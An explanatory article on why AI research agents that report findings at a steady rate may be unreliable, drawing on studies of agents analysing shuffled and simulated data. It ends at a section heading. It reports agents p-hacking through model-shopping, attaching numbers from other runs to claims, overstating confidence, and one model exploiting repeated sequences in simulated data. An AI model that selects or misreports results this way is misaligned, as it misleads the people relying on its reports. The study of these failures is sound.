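# Steady output rates as a warning sign in AI research agents

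## What a report rate is and why a steady one can be a warning

AI research agents plan an investigation, carry it out with tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search, and report conclusions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent more generally as a system built on a large language model that has a goal and the tools to pursue it. Companies and laboratories now use research agents to analyse data, run machine-learning experiments, audit software and write papers. These agents can produce output faster than anyone can check it. Google DeepMind argues that they have made ideas cheap to produce, while testing those ideas remains slow and costly. Readers who cannot check each result rely on rougher signs of quality, such as how often the agent claims to have found something.

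Suppose an analyst gives an agent ten datasets and asks what relationships each one contains. Five contain several strong relationships. The analyst made the other five by shuffling every column independently, so any relationship left between columns is due to chance. The agent returns three or four findings for each of the ten, each time with a chart and a paragraph of explanation. No single report looks wrong, and the analyst has to compare all ten to see that the number of findings did not depend on how many real relationships each dataset contained.

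A *finding* here is anything the agent reports as discovered, such as an effect, an improvement or a bug, whether or not it is real. The *report rate* is the share of cases in which the agent reports a finding or, when cases are hard to separate, the number of findings per unit of time or effort. The *base rate* is the share of cases that contain something to find, which is 50% in the example. A *null case* contains nothing to find, like each of the shuffled datasets. The *false-positive rate* is the share of null cases in which the agent reports a finding. The *detection rate*, also called power, is the share of cases with a real effect or fault in which the agent reports one.

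For the agent in the example, the report rate, the false-positive rate and the detection rate are all 100%. Because it reports findings as often for shuffled datasets as for rich ones, a report from it doesn't change the odds that a dataset contains anything. An agent that reported findings for all five rich datasets and one of the shuffled ones would have a report rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and a report from it would raise those odds. An ordinary user sees only the report rate, because working out the other two rates requires knowing which cases are empty.

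If the material does not set the report rate, the *task framing* probably does, meaning the wording, examples, role, quota or reward that defines a good result for the agent. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey data and opposite goals. The agent told to show that higher vitamin D goes with less depression found a small association (p = 0.0006), while the agent told to show no correlation found none (p = 0.855). Both had to make defensible epidemiological choices, but they could choose which participants to include, how to weight them and what to adjust for. This is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because it used one agent per goal and prompts that named the wanted answer, but it shows that defensible analyses of a single dataset can reach opposite conclusions.

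Rewards may well affect people similarly. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of Registered Reports, a format in which journals guarantee publication whatever the outcome. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so selection for positive results may not explain the whole gap. Still, readers can learn little about how often psychologists' hypotheses are true from a literature in which nearly every study reports a positive result.

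### Steadiness across inputs

An agent with a steady report rate across inputs reports about as much from empty material as from rich material. This is suspicious because, if an agent is more likely to report a real effect than a false one, its report rate has to rise with the share of real effects in the material. A flat rate therefore means either that the agent is not distinguishing real effects from false ones or that the inputs differed less than the analyst supposed.

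Agents do not always behave this way, even under a quota. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had agents audit two Rust packages with a stated target of 25 findings. Earlier audits had found many defects in the first package and few in the second. Each new audit filed between 29 and 53 findings in the first package but only one or two in the second, where the agents reported that they had fallen short of the target. A separate model judged the findings and rated none of those from the second package false. Some of the gap must come from the request, because the audits of the second package covered one class of defect and asked only for unknown defects, while those of the first covered three classes and also accepted known ones.

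A steady report rate can also have a harmless cause. Someone who asks for "the five strongest associations in each file" will get five from every file, and the ranking may be sound, but it would be a mistake to count those five as discoveries. Similarly, if an agent's budget runs out after about ten bugs and every program it audits contains fifty, it will report about ten each time, and all of them may be real.

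An agent that consistently reports no finding also has a steady report rate. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, put yes-or-no research questions to an OpenAI Codex agent, which answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each of eleven real datasets and 100 times on shuffled copies. On a dataset about how children learn from others, the average answer was 34 with the real data and 32 with the shuffled data. The agent evidently behaved much the same with both, but it leaned towards "no" each way, so the similarity is not a sign of false findings. Either the real data held no convincing answer or the agent missed it.

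### Steadiness over time

A steady report rate means that the agent produces the same number of results week after week. Research is seldom this even, because easy results tend to come first, experiments fail, and a new tool or dataset brings a burst of discoveries. Even if the underlying rate of discovery is constant, the weekly count should vary by chance. An agent that averages ten independent discoveries a week should have some weeks with six and others with fourteen. A count of exactly ten every week suggests that something other than discovery determines the count.

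A steady report rate may reflect the production schedule. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that ran for 417 hours and completed 166 papers, an average of one every 2.51 hours. Every proposal that passes an automated quality gate becomes a paper, and after repeated failures the system picks the best draft available. A clear negative result can also become a paper. The number of papers therefore measures throughput, not how many hypotheses held up, so a regular flow of them would not be evidence of fabrication. It would not be evidence of integrity either, since human reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they examined.

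Limited capacity is another ordinary cause of a steady rate. A team that can verify ten bugs a week will publish about ten a week for as long as the backlog lasts. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), an analysis of security fixes in the Linux kernel, describes one possible future in which the rate levels off while many defects remain, because the effort available for finding or repairing them is limited. But a growing rate fits the kernel's weekly counts for 2026 far better than a constant one.

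Standards can also drift without any intent to deceive. When targets become rare, people usually grow stricter about reporting them, but *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people who search for cancerous cells, notes that Levari and colleagues found that people became less strict. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports small effects of this kind. As clear symptoms became less common, participants began to count behaviour that they had previously excluded. An observer who lowers the bar as real targets become rarer will report a steadier number than the number of real targets, while sincerely believing that every report is correct. These experiments on people cannot settle whether AI agents drift in the same way.

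### Four ways to a false finding

When a report rate is suspicious, the false findings can come from honest statistical error, selection among many analyses, misreporting of real outputs, or invention. The rate doesn't show which of these occurred. Only invention is fabrication in the ordinary sense, and the four causes have different remedies.

Honest error is easiest to see through the *p-value*, the usual tool for judging whether a pattern is more than noise. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p values*, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model normally includes the assumption that there is no effect, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, or 5%. It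 follows that a researcher who runs one sound test where there is nothing to find will still get a significant result about one time in twenty. (The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, although people often read it that way.)

Agents also clearly misinterpret results. In one run on shuffled data about extramarital affairs, the agent that Rewolinski and colleagues studied obtained p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, but answered 80 out of 100 in favour of one. It printed both p-values in its explanation, so a reader who knows some statistics could have caught the error.

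Suppose an agent runs 20 independent tests on data in which every null hypothesis is true. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%. If the agent reports that result and omits the other 19, the reader sees what looks like a 1-in-20 event, although the agent was more likely than not to get one. This is *p-hacking*, which means trying several analyses and reporting one because it gives the wanted result. Running 20 tests is acceptable if the analyst discloses all of them, because readers can then discount the significant one. In practice, tests on the same dataset usually overlap, which tends to bring the figure below 64%, but a false positive is still more likely than in a single test.

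The same arithmetic shows how selection can produce a steady yield. If an agent runs exactly 20 independent tests on each of ten pure-noise datasets, three or four datasets should yield no significant results, and the chance that all ten yield at least one is only about 1%. An agent that keeps testing until it finds a significant result avoids these gaps, because its stopping rule determines the yield, not the data. By the sixtieth test, its chance of having found at least one has reached 95%.

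A milder form appears in another run by Rewolinski and colleagues, on shuffled data about chimpanzees cracking nuts. The agent tried several models and found no effect of age or of help from other chimpanzees. One model gave p = 0.012 for sex, and the agent settled on a weak yes. Its explanation mentioned the failed tests, but its conclusion relied on the one favorable result. Together, misread p-values and this kind of model-shopping explained the vast majority of the agent's "yes" answers on shuffled data.

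In misreporting, the agent ran an experiment and obtained a number, but the report attaches the number to a different experiment or draws a conclusion that the output contradicts. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written submissions to one benchmark. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that four of 15 agents working on a particle identification problem proposed a measure and defended it with physics that their own data contradicted.

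Invention means that the agent did no work to produce the result it claims. This is hard to establish, because a number with no source in the surviving files may come from a run that the agent did not save. An agent that reports a real number from the wrong run because it looks better has both selected and misreported a result.

The report rate alone cannot separate these sources, except that a high rate can rule out chance error in single tests. At the 5% level, such tests produce findings in about 5% of null cases, so chance error cannot explain an agent that reports something from nearly every noise dataset. An auditor needs the logs to tell the other sources apart.

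### How direct the evidence is

Most of the relevant studies do not measure steadiness directly. Some count false findings in null cases, where there is nothing to find. Others hold the data fixed and change the wording of the task. Neither design shows whether an agent's report rate stays steady as the data change. An agent with a false-positive rate of 30% may have a detection rate of 90%, so its report rate would still follow the material quite closely. An agent that responds to wording may also respond to data.

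A direct test of whether an agent's report rate depends on its input would run the same agent, with the same instructions, on material with much to find and material with nothing to find. The experiment by Rewolinski and colleagues comes close, although it records the strength of an answer to a set question rather than a count of findings. Its results vary by dataset. When the question was whether an instructor's looks affect teaching ratings, the average answer was 70 with the real data and 7 with the shuffled data, which is far from flat. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to showing a flat report rate. In its simulated financial returns, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B reported success in 40% of samples with no signal and 44% of those with the strongest signal, while the rates of three commercial agents rose with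 the signal. Flat reporting is therefore a fault of particular agents on particular tasks and should not be assumed of all agents.

No published study appears to have tested whether unusually even output over time identifies unreliable AI agents. Perhaps the closest work is *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), which applies a set of visual tools to the first 103 papers from FARS in the order the system produced them. It charts themes, recurring weaknesses and review scores, but does not examine whether the yield is too regular. An automated reviewer gave about three quarters of the papers scores between 5 and 6, which Pal and Mueller take to suggest consistently acceptable quality. It could also mean that the reviewer gives most papers similar scores. *XScientist* (2026) presents a system for long-running autonomous research, with daily reports and success rates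 for each strategy, but does not evaluate the system's reliability over several days. The case for treating even output over time as a warning therefore rests on statistical reasoning, and an auditor who used it today would have no measured false-alarm rate.

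## How report rates should change with the number of true findings

An agent's report rate depends on three quantities: the base rate *b*, the detection rate *p* and the false-positive rate *a*. (Here *p* is a detection rate, not a p-value.) Cases with something to find contribute *b* × *p* to the report rate *R*, and null cases contribute the rest:

*R* = *b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × *a*

Collecting the terms in *b* gives *R* = *a* + (*p* − *a*) × *b*, a straight line that runs from *a*, where every case is null, to *p*, where every case contains something. Its slope, *p* − *a*, is *Youden's index*, a common measure of how well a medical test distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. The index is 1 if the agent makes no errors and 0 if it reports findings equally often whether or not there is anything to find, which makes the line flat. If *p* and *a* stay the same as the base rate changes,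 a flat report rate means that *p* is close to *a*.

The formula is decades old, and researchers now apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts every answer. Every model it grades scores 100%, whatever the model's true accuracy.

Suppose agent A detects 80% of real effects and reports a finding in 10% of datasets with no real effect, while agent B detects 45% and reports a finding in 40% of datasets with no real effect. Each gets 2,000 datasets, of which 100 contain a real effect. Agent A reports 80 real effects and 190 false ones. Agent B reports 45 real effects and 760 false ones, so it looks about three times as productive. If 1,000 of the datasets contain a real effect, A's total rises from 270 to 900, while B's rises only from 805 to 850.

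| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: report rate | 13.5% | 45% |
| Agent A: share of findings that are true | 30% | 89% |
| Agent B: report rate | 40.3% | 42.5% |
| Agent B: share of findings that are true | 6% | 53% |

A user who sees B's reports at only one base rate has no reason to suspect a problem. The problem becomes visible when real effects become ten times as common and B's report rate changes by only about two percentage points. This comparison requires a fair number of datasets. With 100 at each base rate, chance would typically shift the gap between the two report rates by six or seven points. Agent A's rise of 31.5 points would still stand out, but nobody could tell whether B's rate had changed at all.

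Someone who knows *p* and *a* can also solve the formula for the base rate, which gives an estimate of (*R* − *a*) / (*p* − *a*). The correction matters most when real cases are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge decided whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms, with an estimated detection rate of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Where the judge's raw rate was around 20%, the correction changed it by less than one percentage point. But a raw rate of 5%, about the lowest in the study, corrects to roughly 2%, because most of the judge's positives at that level are false.

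When *p* is close to *a*, the correction divides by a number close to zero and becomes useless. An error of one percentage point in *R* moves the estimated base rate by 1.4 points for agent A and by 20 points for agent B. This happens with real systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had Mistral Large grade another model's answers to biology questions and estimated its Youden's index at 0.094, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.247. The interval includes zero, so the verdicts may have carried no information about which answers were right. The same judge had an index of 0.382 on a different model's answers to biology questions, so an auditor can't assume that an index measured on one set of material applies to another.

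A report rate can also stay near zero no matter how many true findings there are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent. When such a judge flags nothing, its 0% rate puts no upper limit on the true failure rate, and setting one requires independent checks by people.

### When the detection and false-positive rates also change

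The line is straight only if *p* and *a* stay constant as the base rate changes, and human observers often shift their standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call purple dots blue. Telling people to be consistent, and paying them for it, did not stop the drift. The same pattern appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

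For such an observer, *a* rises as *b* falls, which keeps the report rate up. Suppose agent A relaxes its standard when real effects become rare. At a base rate of 5%, it now detects 97% of real effects but also reports a finding in 42% of null cases. Its report rate is then about 45%, the same as at a base rate of 50%, although *p* is far above *a* in both conditions. The flat rate is still a useful warning, since about nine in ten of the agent's findings at the lower base rate are false. However, this agent needs a different remedy, a fixed standard, because it can already tell real effects from noise.

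Standards can also tighten. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for rare targets. As targets become rarer and searchers grow stricter, the share of targets they miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%. This shift seems to depend largely on feedback. People who learn whether each answer was right tend to become stricter. Without feedback the shift is smaller or absent, and in sorting tasks like the one with dots it reverses. A stricter standard lowers both *p* and *a* as the base rate falls, so the report rate drops further than it would along a straight line.

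The rates of missed findings and false alarms can change even when the standard stays fixed. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a medical test with a constant threshold in a population that becomes healthier. As the disease becomes rarer, the test misses a larger share of the remaining cases and raises fewer false alarms. The same could happen with research data if material with few effects also tends to have weaker ones.

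There is less evidence about language models. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) made real failures in a routine automated task progressively rarer and measured how far a model engaged in explaining them. Engagement declined as failures became rarer when the results were pooled across all the ways of asking, but pooling hid differences between them. Engagement is not the same as detection, but the result is still a reason to measure *p* and *a* at more than one base rate, using the instructions the agent will receive.

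### Searching a finite pool over time

An agent that keeps searching the same program lowers the base rate by its own work, because each fault it finds leaves one fewer to find. Software engineers often describe this with a model that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979. It starts with *n* faults, and each one that remains has the same chance *c* of turning up in the next hour. If the agent has found *N* faults so far, it finds new ones at a rate of *c* × (*n* − *N*) per hour. Solving that equation gives the expected number after *t* hours:

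*N*(*t*) = *n* × (1 − exp(−*ct*))

With 40 faults and *c* = 0.05 per hour, the first ten hours yield about 15.7 faults, the next ten 9.5 and the ten after that 5.8. Each block yields about 61% as much as the one before. An agent that reports 16 faults in each of the three blocks has made 48 reports on a program with 40 faults, so at least eight of them are false or repeated.

False reports don't necessarily run out this way. If the agent also files one false report an hour, its totals for the three blocks are about 26, 20 and 16. The totals eventually level off at 10, when almost every report is false. A curve that falls and then settles well above zero may therefore mean that few real faults are left to find.

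A short steady stretch is weaker evidence. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) describes a variant of the model in which discovery starts slowly, for instance because people report failures late or one fault hides another. With the same 40 faults and the same *c*, successive ten-hour blocks yield 3.6, 7.0, 7.1, 6.1 and 4.7 faults. Someone who saw only the middle three blocks could think the yield was constant.

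*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists a constant detection rate per fault among the assumptions of the Goel–Okumoto model, but some real faults are much harder to find than others. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by running software on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Their data came from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of inputs added roughly the same number of new bugs, or fewer. So if a fuzzer finds five new bugs between its tenth and twentieth hours, it needs another 20 hours for the next five and 40 more for the five after that. To keep finding new bugs at a steady rate, its operators would have to keep multiplying their machines. Finding the same bugs again takes little computation, so an auditor should remove repeats before looking at how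 the number of bugs grows over time.

Böhme and Falk attribute the pattern to how bugs are distributed, with a few turning up on many inputs and a great many only on rare ones. The rule would fail if all bugs were equally likely to turn up. They also simulated extra machines by rescaling the timings of existing runs, assuming that machines share discoveries instantly, which makes their estimates of the number of machines needed optimistic. An agent that reads code may run out of easy bugs at a different pace from a fuzzer, but any search of fixed material should eventually show diminishing returns unless the effort grows or the tools improve.

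### Why the false-positive rate governs the evidence

How much a single finding should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio of *p* to *a*, not on the difference between them. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases its account of AI-generated false positives on this *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a result looks convincing when its target is present, divided by the probability that it looks convincing when the target is absent. By Bayes's theorem, the odds that a convincing result is true equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio.

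If "convincing" means the agent reports a finding, the ratio is *p*/*a*, or 8 for agent A and 1.125 for agent B. At a base rate of 5%, the odds of a real effect start at 1 to 19. A report from A raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. A report from B raises them to 1.125 to 19, or about 6%. With a ratio of 1, the share of reported findings that are true equals the base rate.

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the denominator, the false-positive rate, because the numerator, the detection rate, cannot exceed 1 and is often close to it already. Raising A's detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase its ratio only from 8 to 10, whereas cutting its false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would increase it to 80. They say generative AI tends to raise the denominator because developers train it to produce output that people find plausible,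 which it can do whether or not the target is present. Polishing the output into a better chart or a more fluent paragraph adds no information about the target beyond what was in the data.

An agent can have a nearly flat line and still provide good evidence, because the line's slope is the difference between two rates, while the strength of the evidence depends on their ratio. If an agent detects 10% of real effects and reports a finding in 1% of null cases, its Youden's index is only 0.09, but its likelihood ratio is 10, better than A's. As the base rate goes from 5% to 50%, its report rate goes from about 1.5% to 5.5%. This is nearly a fourfold rise, though it looks flat on a chart that runs to 100%. For agents that seldom report anything, the proportional change is the more useful measure.

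*Selection* among several analyses, as in p-hacking, raises the denominator further. So does *leakage*, in which information about the right answers gets into the analysis, for example when a researcher uses the test data to choose which variables to include. If one analysis of a null case looks convincing with probability *g*, the best of *m* independent analyses does so with probability 1 − (1 − *g*)^*m*. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, *g* is 2% and the detection rate is 90%, which gives a ratio of 45. After 20 analyses, the denominator rises to 33% and the ratio falls to 2.7. The denominator reaches 50% after about 35 analyses, which would take an agent three and a half days at ten a day.

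Leakage raises *g* itself. Suppose one analysis in ten leaks, and half of the leaked ones look convincing when there is nothing to find. *g* then rises from 2% to 6.8%. After 20 analyses the denominator is 76%, and with the detection rate still at 90% the ratio is about 1.2. Fixing the analysis in advance limits selection but does little about leakage, which requires independent data.

Readers seldom know the denominator, so they overestimate the evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the amount of this overestimate *phantom evidence*. A reader who imagines that a striking output was one of a million possibilities will put the chance of a fluke at one in a million. In the running example, with 20 analyses, the chance of a fluke is one in three. Adding more examples doesn't close the gap, because findings from one system tend to share the same errors. If the correlation between findings is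 0.1, even 1,000 of them provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

Their worked example concerns images that AI systems reconstruct from brain activity. They suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so realism has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. For a test that uses each reconstruction to pick the true picture from 100 candidates, they suppose that genuine ones succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, which gives a ratio of 90 for the same images. A matching test can mislead too. In one reanalysis, reconstructions picked the right picture from two about 75% of the time when compared on the image features that the system had optimised, but did little better than chance on a pixel-based measure.

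Kamitani and Shirakawa admit several weaknesses. The mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. The emphasis on the denominator fits less well where detection rates are low, as in much of psychology and neuroscience, and a stricter test can also lower the numerator. Nobody can say exactly how many analyses a researcher might have tried, so the formula shows where evidence is lost but not how much. The size of the phantom also depends on how many possibilities the reader imagines and on what "target absent" means, and in some fields nobody can construct a suitable null case. The argument is weakest where checking takes little effort, as with computer-checked proofs. Their example also comes from their own earlier work, including an unrefereed reanalysis. They do not measure any research agent's false-positive rate, so their paper explains why the rate matters but does not show that it is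 high.

### Honest causes of a steady rate

A report rate can stay steady for several honest reasons, and an auditor can test for each. If a team has a backlog larger than its capacity, its weekly count measures that capacity. The count should rise when the team adds reviewers, and the queue should lengthen whenever new reports arrive faster than the team can check them. Most of the published findings should also hold up when outsiders recheck them.

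If a *fixed budget* limits the agent's report count, doubling the budget should roughly double the count when there are many true findings. When there are few, the agent should use the whole budget and report less, as the agents in Momeu and Sen's audits did when they fell short of their target of 25. A budget cannot explain a count that stays the same when there is little to find.

If a report format has a fixed number of slots that must all be filled, an auditor can't learn anything from the number of findings, but their strength should still vary with the data. The five strongest associations in a dataset with many true ones should be far stronger than the five strongest in a shuffled copy, which arise only by chance. If the format allows blanks, a sound agent should leave some when it analyses the shuffled copy.

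*Replenished material* can keep a search productive indefinitely. Suppose developers add two new faults an hour to the earlier program with 40 faults and *c* = 0.05. The agent finds faults at the same rate, so the pool stays at 40 and every ten-hour block yields about 20. If the developers stop changing the code, the yield should fall along the Goel–Okumoto curve. The counts should also vary, mostly between about 11 and 29 per block, whereas a full backlog or a form with five slots can produce exactly the same number every time.

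New tools can also replenish the pool by making harder faults detectable. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each better AI model exposes a new set of flaws, which would explain why people keep finding them in heavily searched software. AISLE is a security vendor with an interest in that conclusion, but the claim can be tested. If it is true, discoveries should jump when a new tool arrives and then decline until the next one.

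Finally, someone may have *chosen the cases to be equally promising*. The base rate is then the same in every batch, so the report rate will be steady for any values of *p* and *a* and does not show whether the agent is any good. The rate should fall when the same agent works on unselected cases. Selecting cases this way can also raise the false-positive rate, since null cases that pass a filter for promising ones tend to resemble real ones. Testing the agent on shuffled data that never went through the filter may therefore make it look more reliable than it is on the cases it normally receives.

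## Experiments on data where the truth is known

An analyst who generates the data can measure an agent's false-positive and detection rates. Liu gave simulated financial returns to four research agents, in the most direct test so far of whether the rate at which agents report findings changes with what is in the data. The results also show how much one sentence of instruction can change that rate.

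### Simulated returns with and without a signal

Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed series that might help predict them. It had to either build a forecasting model that it expected to beat the historical mean (the average of all earlier returns) or conclude that no model would. It could make up to 40 calls to run code and try out models. A separate program then scored the submitted model on another 360 months that the agent could not see.

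Liu generated 350 samples. In 110 of them, none of the eight series was related to future returns. In each of the other 240, a single series explained 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of the variation in the next month's return. All four agents worked on the same samples. The three commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. The fourth was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

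For comparison, Liu ran a conventional regression test on each of the eight series and on the asset's own average return over the previous 12 months. To allow for the nine tests, Liu applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be well below 5% and loosens the threshold step by step for the rest. The corrected tests found a predictor in 8% of the 110 null samples. In 16% of the same samples, Sol reported that its model would beat the mean. Opus did so in 34%, Qwen in 35% and Terra in 44%.

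Thirty of the null samples contained a slow-moving decoy that can mislead regression tests. The other 80 null samples are the same as the 80 samples with the strongest signal, except that they have no signal, so they give the fairest estimate of Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false-positive rate).

| | Reports success, no signal | Reports success, strongest signal | Youden's index |
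|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% | 0.38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | 84% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% | 0.04 |

Qwen is the clearest published case of a report rate that stays steady regardless of how much there is to find. With 80 samples in each condition, the margin of error on its four-point rise is about 15 points either way, so its true index could be zero or nearly 0.2, but it is well below the others. Its verdicts were also unstable. Liu ran 40 of the samples three times, and all three of Qwen's verdicts agreed in 45% of the null samples and 15% of those with the strongest signal. Three independent random draws at Qwen's overall rates would agree a little over a quarter of the time. For the commercial agents, all three verdicts agreed in 70% to 85% of samples. Qwen's results show that an agent can keep a steady rate across a batch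 of cases while its verdict on any one of them is close to random.

The three commercial agents have similar indices, but a positive report from Sol is stronger evidence than one from Opus or Terra. The ratio of detections to false positives is about 3.5 for Sol, 2 for Opus and Terra, and 1.1 for Qwen. If one sample in ten contained a signal this strong, a positive report from Sol would raise the probability of a signal from 10% to about 28%. A positive report from Terra would raise it to about 18%, and one from Qwen to about 11%.

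Liu also considered a forecaster who uses an agent's model when the agent recommends it and the historical mean otherwise. With the strongest signal, this strategy reduced squared forecast error by 0.16% to 0.17% for the commercial agents, less than the 0.23% reduction from following the regression test. Following Qwen's advice increased the error by 5.74%.

Rewolinski and colleagues found that Codex, a commercial agent, responded similarly to planted signals. They kept the explanatory variables of eleven real datasets but replaced each outcome with a synthetic one. The variables explained 0%, 1% or 10% of this new outcome. As the signal grew, the agent's answers moved towards "yes" in all but two datasets. In those two, the planted relationship was the opposite of the one in the question, and the answers correctly moved towards "no". On the original data, the agent consistently answered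 "yes" for five of the eleven datasets, and these answers were clearly distinct from its answers to noise. For a sixth dataset, about schools, the average answer was a weak yes of 56 out of 100, but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to pass the researchers' check.

### Whether the agents broke any rule

Liu did not tell the agents how much evidence they needed before reporting success. The false-positive rates therefore describe the agents' own implicit standards, and it would be unfair to call them violations of a 5% limit that nobody had set. Liu also asked the agents to forecast whether a model would win, which is a different question from the one tested by the regression. Someone who thinks a win is slightly more likely than not can honestly answer yes to a forecast.

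The agents seem to have used roughly that standard. Each also stated a probability that its model would beat the mean, and in all 3,990 commercial runs without the 5% rule described below, the verdict was positive exactly when that probability was at least 50%. But the probabilities were too high. After a positive verdict, the commercial agents gave their models an average chance of 59% to 69%, but only 35% to 48% of the models beat the mean. Qwen's average was 54%, and 8% of its models beat the mean. A model that uses a real but weak predictor can still lose over 360 months, so the share of models that lost isn't a false discovery rate. Knowing the stated probability as well as the verdict barely helped predict which models would win.

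Searching without enough correction may explain part of the excess. An analyst who reported the best of the eight series without adjusting for the other seven would have claimed success in 51% of the 80 comparable null samples, because at least one series passed an ordinary 5% test by chance. The rates for Opus, Terra and Qwen, 36% to 42%, fall between that rate and the corrected test's.

### Comparison with an equally permissive test

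The regression test detected a predictor in 56% of the samples with the strongest signal. Opus and Terra detected more, but they also reported far more false positives. Their higher detection rates may not mean that they search better, because any test can detect more if it accepts weaker evidence. Liu therefore loosened the regression test until it produced as many false positives as each agent, and then compared detection rates.

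Liu set the looser threshold in two ways, once using 8,000 newly simulated null samples and once using the 80 null samples that the agents had analysed, which happened to contain unusually many misleading series. With the threshold from the 8,000 samples, the commercial agents detected between 3 and 10 percentage points less than an equally permissive test. With the threshold from the 80 samples, Opus detected 6 points more than the test, Terra 11 points more and Sol 1 point less. The interval for each of these differences includes zero, so the experiment doesn't show that the commercial agents were better or worse than the test.

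Qwen did clearly worse by both methods. A regression test with Qwen's 40% false-positive rate would have detected roughly 70% to 86% of the strongest signals, whereas Qwen detected 44%.

The design favours the test, because each sample contained at most one true predictor, with a simple linear effect, and the test examined that predictor directly. An agent that can find complicated relationships had no chance to show it. The results also come from four agents with one set of tools. OpenAI offered Sol and Terra only under undated names, so it could have changed the models behind them during the study.

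### Stating a threshold

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent to report success only if it would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The sentence did not specify which test to use. Liu gave the new instructions to the three commercial agents and reran Sol and Terra without the added sentence for comparison.

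On the 110 null samples, Opus's false-positive rate fell from 34% to 3%, Sol's from 20% to zero and Terra's from 41% to 1%. Across the three agents, 100 verdicts on these samples changed from positive to something else, and none changed the other way. The agents could therefore apply a much stricter standard when asked. Opus had only three false positives under the rule, so its true rate could still be as high as 8%.

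Detection of the strongest signal also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol. Calculated with all 110 null samples, Youden's index barely changed for Opus (0.40 to 0.42) but fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for Terra and from 0.39 to 0.06 for Sol. Liu estimated that a regression test with a 1% false-positive rate would still detect about 25% of these signals, so Sol and Terra missed more of them than the stricter standard required.

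The sentence made Opus's positive reports clearly more reliable. The ratio of detections to false positives rose from about 2 to about 15, although the second number is imprecise because it is based on only three false positives. Sol's report rate became nearly flat for a different reason from Qwen's. Sol now reported almost nothing, whether or not there was a signal.

### One sentence about earlier research

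In another experiment, Liu gave the commercial agents a sentence saying either that forecasting was very unlikely to work or that earlier research pointed to a real signal. Each agent analysed the same 160 samples with each sentence and with the neutral instructions. Opus reported success in 32% of samples after the sceptical sentence, 46% under neutral instructions and 61% after the optimistic one. The corresponding figures were 19%, 38% and 59% for Sol, and 34%, 68% and 87% for Terra.

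Some response to such a sentence is reasonable, because a forecaster should need less new evidence to expect a signal if earlier research really does point to one. But Liu attached both versions of the sentence to the same data, so it carried no information about the sample. The optimistic version also raised the number of positive verdicts on null samples. A user who tells an agent what to expect and then treats its findings as independent confirmation is partly counting the original expectation twice.

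This experiment has a technical flaw. Liu built these samples by redrawing shocks from a limited pool of historical ones, and some of the models that Terra submitted exploited the repeated sequences. Terra's gap between the optimistic and sceptical versions was 53 points. When Liu recoded every run with such a model in the way least favourable to the result, the gap was still 42 points, so the flaw cannot explain the effect.

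### How much damage search does

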